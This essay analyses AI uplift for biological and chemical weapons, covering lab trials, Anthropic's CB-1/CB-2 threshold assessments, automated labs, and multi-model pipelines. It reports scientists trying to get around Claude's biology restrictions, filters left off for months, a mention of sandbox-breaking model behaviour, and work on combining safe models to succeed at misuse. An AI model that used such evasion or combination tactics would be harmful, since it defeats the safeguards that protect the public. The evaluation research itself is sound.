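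Models raised the novices' accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On a virology test they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts with only the internet. They beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored even higher alone, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

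The exception was a set of long virology problems, on which novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. The team had given everyone the published paper containing the central method, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, models may add little when everyone can read the relevant document. The evidence for this is weak because the team also accidentally omitted part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

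*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, infers from this study that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The contrast with Active Site's 1.42 fits that view, but the two studies also differ in their participants, tasks and scoring. The computer-based study was also less rigorous. Its written questions relied on ten people, who took turns in a fixed pattern rather than at random.

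Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap hasn't closed. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about real laboratory procedures, models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental results than at judging which approach an expert would prefer. Trained researchers may notice something similar. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

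### Mistakes made before anyone reached the bench

The trial's records give some reason to doubt that manual skill was the main obstacle. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND, went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on cloning, which begins with choosing which of the available materials to use and how to combine them, a decision that people can make entirely at a computer.

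Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person used in their last attempt and found that only 33 had the right materials, and 29 of those also had the right method. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded.

More than half of the 60 had therefore made a choice that would have caused even an expert to fail. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of twelve. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at bench work. But it suggests that, for the group with access to the models, the models' advice was a large part of the bottleneck at the hardest task. Joe Torres, one of the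 trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

An expert could have corrected those answers, and so could a better model. Hong and colleagues similarly point out that people who already know the field can ask precise questions and spot a bad answer, while novices may not know that anything is wrong. Lack of knowledge and lack of manual skill are different bottlenecks, and a developer who says that a model can't replace practical experience has addressed only the second.

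### Newer models and skilled helpers

The models' advice has since improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in every run of a computer-based design task. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices averaged 78% with models and 17% without on what appears to be the same task. Opus 4.6's perfect score weakens any claim that relies on the errors of 2025, though it doesn't show that a novice could carry out the design.

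No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since better models, more practised users and tools that automate laboratory work could change the outcome. A repeat could considerably alter judgements about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The exact ratio means little, because people in the forecasters' field had expected far more completions in the first trial than there were.

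The trial also didn't measure how much a skilled helper would add, because it had no group in which an expert did the hardest step. Measuring that would take two more groups of novices, both with a trained biologist doing the cloning but only one with access to models. Active Site's ready-made DNA came closest to this, but it replaced the product of one step and provided nobody to advise on the others. Developers such as Anthropic have assessed models with expert users, and robots may eventually take over some of the bench work, but this trial tested neither. Its result applies to novices working alone, with models from mid-2025.

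## Anthropic's weapons assessments for users with different skills

A trained biologist or chemist might benefit much more from a language model than the novices in Active Site's trial did. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, accounts for this with two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for people with basic technical training and one for well-resourced teams. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that its best model could significantly help well-resourced teams but had not reached the second threshold.

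### What CB-1 and CB-2 require

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives both definitions. CB-1 covers known kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

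CB-2 covers new weapons. It applies to a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the bottleneck, so that the team could complete the whole project without the specialist.

Neither threshold requires the model to work alone, whereas OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks excludes human intervention. At CB-2, people can supply the money, the laboratory and a good deal of scientific skill. The model has to help with the bottleneck step, which is the part that needs a world-leading specialist. If a team already employs such a specialist, a model that only speeds up the team's work doesn't reach CB-2.

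Anthropic adopted this wording two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 verdict. According to the policy history in Anthropic (2026), the company had added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the previous wording focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. But a model can help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace any of them, so the new wording is harder to meet in at least that respect.

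### Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards

Anthropic's approach to the lower threshold goes back to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and check that the model didn't need still more. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model lacked the relevant capabilities before it could release the model without the stronger safeguards, but it could adopt them without proving that the model was dangerous.

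Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 reported separate tests for several parts of the problem. These included virology questions, computational biology tasks, red teaming by experts and a trial of whether the models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. On tests like these, Anthropic treated a low enough score as evidence that a model lacked a dangerous capability and a high enough score as a reason to assume that it had one.

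In the long-form virology tasks, a model designs a complex process from beginning to end and receives one score covering all the steps. Anthropic still uses these tasks and considers a score above 0.80 notable.

A combined score can hide a bottleneck. Suppose a task has five equally weighted steps, and a model gets full marks on four and none on the fifth. Averaging the steps gives 0.80, which makes the model look capable even though it would fail the task alone. Multiplying them gives zero, so the model looks harmless, but anyone who could do the fifth step could finish the task with its help. Combined scores can also drop for trivial reasons. On one of the long tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored 0.77, compared with 0.81 for an earlier model, because its shorter answers left out small steps that earned marks. Anthropic didn't think the model had become less capable.

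Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said Opus 4 had done better in tests than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of uplift that required them, not because it had found that a novice with the model could make a weapon.

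According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy put less emphasis on scores that rule a capability in or out and more on overall risk. By June, Anthropic presumed that a model as capable as Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It therefore no longer relied on an inability argument for novices, but on monitoring, security against theft of the model, and filters that block dangerous requests.

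Those safeguards have had gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the gap lasted 11 months and that Anthropic had downgraded its February verdict.

### The expert studies of Mythos 5

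For CB-2, Anthropic still had to decide whether the model was capable enough. Anthropic ran several studies in which scientists worked with Mythos 5. The crop study in the table below used the final model, and the others used an earlier version without its safeguards.

| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical agents | Seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet | Moderate uplift overall, and better results than the internet group |
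| Catastrophic biological scenarios | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models | Moderate to high uplift on most stages, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Protecting a crop from disease | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models | Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs |
| Biological red teaming | Internal specialists and a panel from Deloitte, a consulting firm | Two experts rated the model as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist |

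The crop study gave the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2. In this harmless stand-in for weapons work, each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on closely related problems. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans on scientific quality and feasibility, and estimated that producing one without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days, or 72.5 on average.

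Anthropic took the result to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but the study had only six pairs, and all of them used the model, so we don't know how large the specialists' advantage on this task would have been without it. The ranking could also easily be due to luck. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and they could sometimes do so even if it did matter.

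The biological scenario study suggests the opposite. Each team had a PhD biologist, but Anthropic calls them "non-expert teams", presumably because none of the biologists specialised in the relevant field. The teams thought the model had helped them, though least with acquiring and producing material. But under scrutiny, every plan had a critical gap.

The chemistry trial had a comparison group, but one unusually strong or weak chemist among three could change the result a lot. Anthropic also reports its findings as ratings such as "moderate", which are hard to compare with a success rate. In red teaming, chemists rated the uplift as at or near a specialist's level, but only in a few areas.

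Automated tests allowed a comparison with more people. On a task that involves predicting how biological sequences will perform, Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 participants recruited from the top of the US job market in that field. Anthropic treats success on this task as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. The task also comes with data and a correct answer, while a long project requires somebody to decide what is worth trying.

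### Could experts supply what the model lacked?

Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below CB-2. The first was weak open-ended thinking. The model was good at combining and extending published work, but it rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, and its designs were often needlessly complicated. The second was poor strategic judgement. It accepted the user's framing of a problem, carried out plans in which it had identified flaws, and underestimated how errors would build up over a long project. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

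The reviewers also found smaller problems. The model made calculation mistakes, invented references, gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions, and lost track of requirements in long sessions. Anthropic expects that better software and prompts could reduce the invented references and lost requirements. METR's guidance treats failures with easy general fixes as spurious, so these two problems are weak evidence of inability.

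Anthropic considered that expert users could make up for some of the weaknesses. It reports that participants used their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation, and that the model's laboratory instructions stayed superficial until an expert refined them. In chemistry, users with more expertise got more out of the model. Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams and to "materially increase their chances of success". It could therefore write that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and still judge that it hadn't reached CB-2, because that judgment was about whether the model could replace experts rather than help them.

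Anthropic argues that a team using the model would still need a first-rate specialist to supply good judgement, so the barrier that CB-2 describes remains. The verdict therefore differs from an ordinary weakest-link claim, which would hold that the model's poor judgement makes it useless to everybody.

Whether that is true depends on how much expertise it takes to tell when the model's plan is too optimistic. If any experienced biologist can tell, a well-resourced team already has the necessary judgement and the model's weakness won't stop it, but the weakness matters a great deal if only a world-leading specialist can. The two biological studies suggest different answers, since generalists did very well at protecting a crop but teams with a PhD biologist produced plans with critical gaps. The tasks were too different, and the groups too small, to settle the question.

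A better experiment would give the same task to generalists and specialists and let half of each group use the model. If generalists with the model matched specialists without it, that would be direct evidence that the model can substitute for a specialist. Comparing specialists with and without the model would show how much it adds for a team that already has a specialist. The crop study had only the two groups that used the model.

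Skilled users are also a practical concern. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. The Greek outlet Dnews, in *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, described five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins, and said the researchers had tried to get around restrictions in each one. Anthropic didn't claim that any of them meant to make a weapon. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, objected that many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology. The cases are therefore poor evidence of weapons work, but they show that trained scientists wanted the model's help enough to try to evade its restrictions.

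### Safeguards for a model just below the threshold

Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold and might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas", so it didn't rely on the CB-2 verdict alone. It added new filters for advanced biology to Fable 5, the version for general use. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers these filters goes to a weaker model, which at the time was Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted users can apply for access to the full biological capabilities of Mythos 5.

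These filters make the verdict less important for ordinary users, but they also hinder some legitimate research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that they caught a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions.

The filters offer less protection against a capable government. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting the model without safeguards if it tried hard enough, for example by stealing it. Anthropic had no indication that states were making this a priority. But a state with its own weapons scientists could also get the most use from the model, because it is best able to supply the judgement that Mythos 5 lacks. Anthropic judged the overall risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

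### Claude Opus 5 and the September models

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reached the same conclusion from much less evidence. Anthropic ran only automated tests, because it didn't think the model was more capable than Mythos 5. The two models performed about equally on those tests.

| | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with expert users | Yes | None |
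| Long virology tasks (above 0.80 is notable) | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images (experts average 0.221) | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Predicting how biological sequences perform | Above the 90th percentile of human participants | Slightly better than Mythos 5 |
| CB-1 | Treated as reached | Treated as reached |
| CB-2 | Not reached, but "much less clear" than before | Not reached |

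For Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions of the model, which may slightly overstate its performance. When both models could study graded reports of earlier attempts at the sequence task, Opus 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 on all but one measure. Anthropic considered this consistent with limits on long scientific tasks.

Anthropic's most detailed evidence that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 came from a longer project, in which each model had to plan a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a $10,000 budget and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs in ranked order. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs. In one, it delivered 17 unranked designs and gave up on part of the goal. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work.

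Three runs are few for such an important comparison, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't repeated the experiment at scale. METR would class Opus 5's failure, excessive checking, as a tradeoff, and a supervising scientist might have told it to stop checking and start designing. The models planned the campaign autonomously, but CB-2 concerns what a team can do with a model, and a team would probably notice if the model went silent for eight hours.

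In *Claude Opus 5* (thezvi), Mowshowitz similarly judged that Opus 5 was weaker than the Mythos models on cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. His judgment supports the ranking of the two models, but it isn't an independent test.

Because of this verdict, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. By November, it was also using Opus 5 to answer the biology requests that the newest version of Fable blocked, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had therefore decided that Opus 5 was safe enough to answer requests that it wouldn't let its strongest public model answer.

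On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It again judged that their underlying model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, this time "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month. In November, Anthropic was still sending blocked biology requests to the older Opus 5, perhaps because it considered Opus 5.5 more sensitive in this field. Cost or convenience could also explain the choice, and the choice isn't evidence that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2.

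### The case for and against the CB-2 verdicts

The main argument for Anthropic's threshold resembles the one for OpenAI's Critical level. Replacing a specialist could increase the number of groups able to develop a new weapon, while helping a group that already has a specialist adds to an existing threat. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Claude Sonnet 5 in June, when it assessed the uplift to threat actors "who otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons. On this view, assessments should test strategic judgement because it is a large part of what a leading specialist contributes.

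Anthropic also argues that test scores tend to overstate what models achieve in practice. Good results required scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several attempts, and performance fell quickly when users steered the model badly. A model hasn't replaced an expert if only an expert can get expert-level work from it.

Critics can reply that the definition leaves out much of the danger. With the model's help, a team with one overworked specialist might finish a project years earlier, or finish one it would have abandoned, even if the model replaced nobody. The earlier wording, about assisting expert-backed teams, covered this case more naturally. Anthropic's own description of what Mythos 5 could do for such teams makes a strong case that the model would have met that definition. The new wording may describe the most serious threat better, as Anthropic says, but the timing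 of the change makes the verdict less reassuring.

The process is open to criticism too. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi), written after that model's release in February 2026, Mowshowitz agreed that ASL-3 was the right level for it. But he thought how Anthropic made such decisions was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer by Opus 5. Anthropic brings in outside experts for some tests, but one of its own officers makes the final decision. The studies of Mythos 5 were small, and participants often rated the model's help themselves.

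The verdict on Mythos 5 is defensible under the current definition, because no study showed a team completing a whole project that would otherwise have needed a leading specialist. That verdict also mattered less than the one on Opus 5, because Anthropic restricted Mythos 5's biological capabilities anyway. The case for Opus 5 is weaker. Anthropic gave that model lighter protection in biology largely because of three autonomous runs and a comparison with a model it had itself judged borderline.

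## Automated laboratories, specialised software and second models

In Active Site's trial and Anthropic's expert studies, people supplied what the model lacked, but machines can sometimes do this instead. A robot can run an experiment, specialised software can make predictions that a language model can't, and a second language model can write the plan or advise on a hard decision. Researchers have tried each of these on harmless tasks.

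### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston, reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. GPT-5's task was to find mixtures that produced a standard fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

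GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each used to test 78 mixtures four times. A program rejected designs that broke the rules or that the equipment couldn't carry out. The robots combined the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the fluorescence, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The process ran for six rounds in six months.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives the same total but counts only 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in the six rounds. The other hundred or so plates may have held trial runs and follow-up tests. Each mixture normally had four copies, so 36,000 mixtures means roughly 144,000 individual reactions.

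The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 another research group achieved in 2025, and it yielded 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues took the older figures from that group's publication, so differences between the two laboratories could explain part of the gain. Both percentages also come from tests in small tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen than in the robots' plates, and staff ran the tube tests by hand in at least one round. In the plates, the cheapest mixture yielded 0.29 grams per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for the older mixture and 0.72 for another of GPT-5's mixtures.

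### What Ginkgo's staff still did

Smith and colleagues say that human work in the experiments was mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. This work involved many people. According to the paper's list of contributions, eight of its 46 authors from Ginkgo made the cell extract, seven assembled the DNA and five prepared stock solutions. Others monitored the laboratory remotely. Staff also wrote all the robots' instructions, because the team had decided not to let GPT-5 do so.

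People also fixed problems with the experiments. GPT-5 wrote in its notes on the first round that identical reactions were giving very different results. Staff then reformulated several stock solutions and tested them by hand. Typical variation afterwards fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates. After the third round, staff improved the cell extract and changed the DNA template.

Performance jumped in the fourth round, which used the new extract and DNA. By then the team had also given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the other group's paper, which contained the record-holding recipe. The team didn't test these changes separately or compare GPT-5 with scientists or ordinary optimisation software designing plates for the same robots, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-5 itself contributed.

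The robots removed one bottleneck, since a team could hardly have pipetted 144,000 reactions by hand in that time. Most of the remaining human work was in setup, materials and repair. It included cloning, the step that had stopped many novices in Active Site's trial. The next project of this kind can reuse the software and robot instructions, but somebody will still have to make the extract and notice when a solution has gone wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that the work needed experienced operators.

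The program that checked GPT-5's designs was also outside help. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, but the team had generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail the check. GPT-5 would have looked less reliable if it had been tested without the program.

A developer can't infer from this experiment that laboratory work no longer limits what a model can do. GPT-5 chose ingredients and amounts for a procedure that experts had already set up, and it couldn't order a different kind of experiment. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a laboratory would also need its staff to prepare the materials, and the staff would have a chance to ask what they were for. That protection depends on how the laboratory is run, which a test of the model doesn't measure.

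### Agents that run scientific software

Attackers have connected language models to ordinary security tools, but scientific software can be harder to operate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find and run specialist models, which are AI systems trained for one scientific job. The agents used three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model (one anyone can download), and had 5 to 20 minutes per task. The information they received ranged from nothing extra to full instructions for running the right specialist model.

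| Task | Language model alone | Specialist model, run by the researchers | Agent with access to the specialist (average) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating galaxies' redshift from images | −2.70 | 0.75 | −0.11 | 76% |
| Recognising a type of DNA region | −0.03 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 89% |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 62% |
| Answering astronomy questions | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 95% |

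A perfect score is 1 on every task. The averages leave out runs that ended without an answer.

On the DNA and RNA tasks, the language model's answers were useless without the specialist tool, so the tool supplied a missing ability rather than just saving time. However, when the language model worked alone, it had to answer directly and could not write and run code. An agent that could run code might have built a crude substitute for the specialist tool.

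On the redshift task, the agents closed 75% of the gap between the language model and the specialist, which is the measure Wiedmann and colleagues mainly report. This result is worse than it first appears, because guessing the average redshift every time would have scored zero and closed 78% of the gap. More than half of the completed runs did little or no better than that. The specialist software could do the task, but most agents failed to use it effectively.

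On the astronomy questions, the language model was more accurate than the specialist tool and should have ignored it. The agents used the tool in 99.8% of runs, and their accuracy fell from 97% to about 69%. Access to a tool can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

On all three tasks where the specialist was better, instructions mattered more than the size of the language model, much as information had in RangeFactory's simulated attacks. This may not hold for every model, since Claude Sonnet 5 benefited more from extra time. The results were also noisy, with about 54% of the variation in scores among serious attempts coming from repeating the same setup, so an evaluator learns little from seeing one agent fail with a tool.

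### One model plans and another carries out the plan

Language models can also divide a task between them. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026; not the RangeFactory team) paired models on five kinds of ordinary work. One model wrote a plan and the other used tools to carry it out. For comparison, a single model did both jobs.

| Task | Planner | Executor | Planner's model in both roles | Executor's model in both roles | Pair |
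|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 68.2% | 20.2% | 76.2% |
| Software repair | MiniMax-M2.7 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
| Software repair | GPT-OSS-20B | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.1% | 20.2% | 55.6% |
| Software repair | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.1 | 66.4% | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| General tool use | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 68.5% | 80.4% |
| Medical records | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 71.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

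Pairing two models could also save money. On software repair, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 together cost about 2 cents per task, less than GPT-5.4 alone. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.2% at $1.28 per problem. When Opus did only the planning and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B did the rest, the pair scored 80.6% at 11 cents per problem.

The most important result for a weakest-link claim comes from pairing two weak models. MiniMax-M2.7 repaired only a fifth of the software when it wrote its own plans, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, repaired 8%. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote the plans and MiniMax-M2.7 carried them out, they repaired more than half. Planning was evidently MiniMax-M2.7's bottleneck, and a model with a lower overall score could do that step for it. A developer who looks for helpers only among stronger models would miss a case like this.

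Jiang and colleagues also replaced a small Qwen model with a larger one in each role, and found that the bottleneck, and so the step that needs a helper, depends on the task. On medical records, a better planner added 29 points on average and a better executor added 3. On questions about financial documents, a better executor added 34 points, while a better planner lowered the score by about 6.

A second model can also help with individual decisions. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a feature that lets a cheap model do the work and consult Opus 4.6 when it gets stuck. The advice is usually only 400 to 700 tokens long. On a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. With the advisor, it scored 29% lower than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, but cost 85% less per task. Anthropic ran these tests on a product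 it sells, but they suggest that brief advice can double a model's score if the model requests it at the right moment.

### When a handover goes wrong

Two good models can also do worse together than either does alone. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 each repaired about two-thirds of the software when working alone, but only 32% when Opus planned and GLM carried out the plans. GLM-5.1 scored 72% with plans from GPT-OSS-20B, so the drop wasn't simply because it was bad at following plans. Opus's plans worked well when Opus carried them out but badly when GPT-5.4 did. The plans may have left out details that Opus could work out for itself, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

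Handovers in the middle of a task provide more direct evidence about lost information. In *AgentBaton* (2026), researchers stopped a model 30% or 75% of the way through a task and had another continue. When GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 handed work to a cheaper model, the cheaper model usually did better with the earlier record directly in its context than with a log file. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show the same pattern. The researchers hypothesise that this is partly because OpenAI hides Sol's full reasoning, so the next model can see what Sol did but not all of its reasons.

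Giving a second model more information can also make its work worse. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) examines coding tasks that a weaker model starts and a stronger one finishes. The stronger model receives the weaker one's mistaken ideas and dead ends along with its progress, and removing the earlier record was the best way to recover quality. Poor plans can also lower performance. In *PEAR* (2025), pairs with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner scored only about 30%, and a better executor made little difference.

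These failures offer some protection, but it isn't very durable. An evaluator who sees a pair fail may only have chosen a bad way to pass work between the models. Someone else could get a much better result from the same models by changing the format of the plan or swapping their roles.

### Why a verdict can expire

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combinations of models could succeed at misuse tasks where each model alone did not. It recommends that developers keep testing a model for as long as it is deployed, because any new release could create new risks.

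A weakest-link inability claim assumes that nobody and nothing else will do the bottleneck step. Suppose a model finishes a project 60% of the time when something else does that step, and the best available tool succeeds at the step 5% of the time. If the two rates are independent, the project succeeds 3% of the time. A new tool that succeeds at the step 80% of the time would raise the project's success rate to 48% without any change to the model.

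Something like this has already happened on harmless tasks. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B plans written by Qwen3.5-27B. With these plans, Qwen3-4B solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems. Qwen3-32B, which is from the same generation as Qwen3-4B and eight times its size, solved 27.4% without a plan. Because Qwen3.5-27B is from a later generation, no test at Qwen3-4B's release could have included its plans.

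Expiry matters less in this example because the newer Qwen model could probably have solved many of those problems alone, so anyone who had it would have had little use for the old one. Wang and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 66.9% alone and 68.0% when it planned for Qwen3.5-27B. An expired verdict matters most when neither model can do the project alone, as with GPT-OSS-20B and MiniMax-M2.7.

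An inability claim can become outdated even without a new model. Someone may publish clear instructions for a difficult piece of software, the price of a service may fall, or a company may make it easier to connect two models. Anthropic, for example, advertises its advisor feature as a one-line change to a program. OpenAI's definition of Critical for cyberattacks counts tools towards a model's capability, so a better tool could in principle move an unchanged model over the threshold.

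An inability argument has to hold for as long as the model is in use, so a weakest-link claim requires a forecast of what other companies will release. If the forecast proves wrong, a developer can add safeguards to a model it hosts but can't recall copies of weights it has published.

Retesting every combination after each release would be impractical, since just 20 models make 380 pairings of a planner with a different executor. With less work, a developer can supply the bottleneck step once, as well as an expert could, and measure how often the model then succeeds. If the model still fails by a wide margin, a better helper for that step is unlikely to change the verdict. If it usually succeeds, the verdict depends on which helpers were available at the time, and the developer should say which ones it considered and when it will check again.

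## Rules for crediting a model that can do part of a chain

A developer may know how well a model does at each step, and who might help with the rest, but it still has to decide how much credit to give the model for the steps it can do. There are four plausible rules: use the model's lowest score on any step, multiply the success rates of all the steps, measure the success rate with outside help, or estimate how much money and time the model would save an attacker. The choice of rule can determine whether a model looks harmless or dangerous.

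### A project with five steps

Suppose a group attempts a five-step project. It succeeds at each of the first four steps 30% of the time without a model and 90% of the time with one. It succeeds at the fifth step only 2% of the time, with or without the model. A specialist who agreed to help could raise that rate to 50%. The group's chance of finishing is the product of the five rates.

| Who helps the group | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Gain from the model |
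|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.016% | 1.3% | 1.3 points |
| A specialist who can do only the fifth step | 0.4% | 32.8% | 32.4 points |
| A specialist who can also do the other four steps, each with 90% success | 32.8% | 32.8% | None |

The model triples the success rate at four steps, so it multiplies the chance of finishing by 3⁴, or 81, whether or not the group has a helper who can do only the fifth step. But the chance rises from about 1 in 6,200 to 1 in 76 without the helper, and from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 3 with the helper. A developer who reported only the 81-fold increase would leave out this difference.

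The four rules give very different results for this model.

| Rule | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest step score | 2% | The actor has no help with the weakest step |
| Product of the steps | 1.3% | The actor needs every step and gets one try at each |
| Assisted success rate | 65.6% if the fifth step always succeeds, 32.8% with this specialist | A helper exists and could not do the rest alone |
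| Cost saved | Depends on the price of each step | The actor can do or buy every step at some price |

### Lowest scores and products

If evaluators measure each step only in runs that reached it, the whole chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. A very low score on a necessary step is therefore good evidence that an actor with no outside help on that step will rarely complete the chain.

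The lowest score on any step is a poor measure of uplift. If a group succeeds at its weakest step 2% of the time, its lowest score stays at 2% even when a model raises its success at the other steps from 30% to 90%, so the rule misses everything the model contributes. The lowest score can also come from a different step in each model. *ExploitBench* (2026) measured how often nine models reached each stage of control over a browser engine, given that they had reached the previous one. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.6, could usually trigger a flaw but rarely got any further. Another four, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got past that point and stopped at the next barrier. Claude Mythos Preview had no such barrier, and when it reached the second-highest level of control, it went on to the highest in 18 of 21 cases. Help that got Haiku past its first barrier would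 be no use to Opus, so a developer should record the success rate at every stage, not just the lowest.

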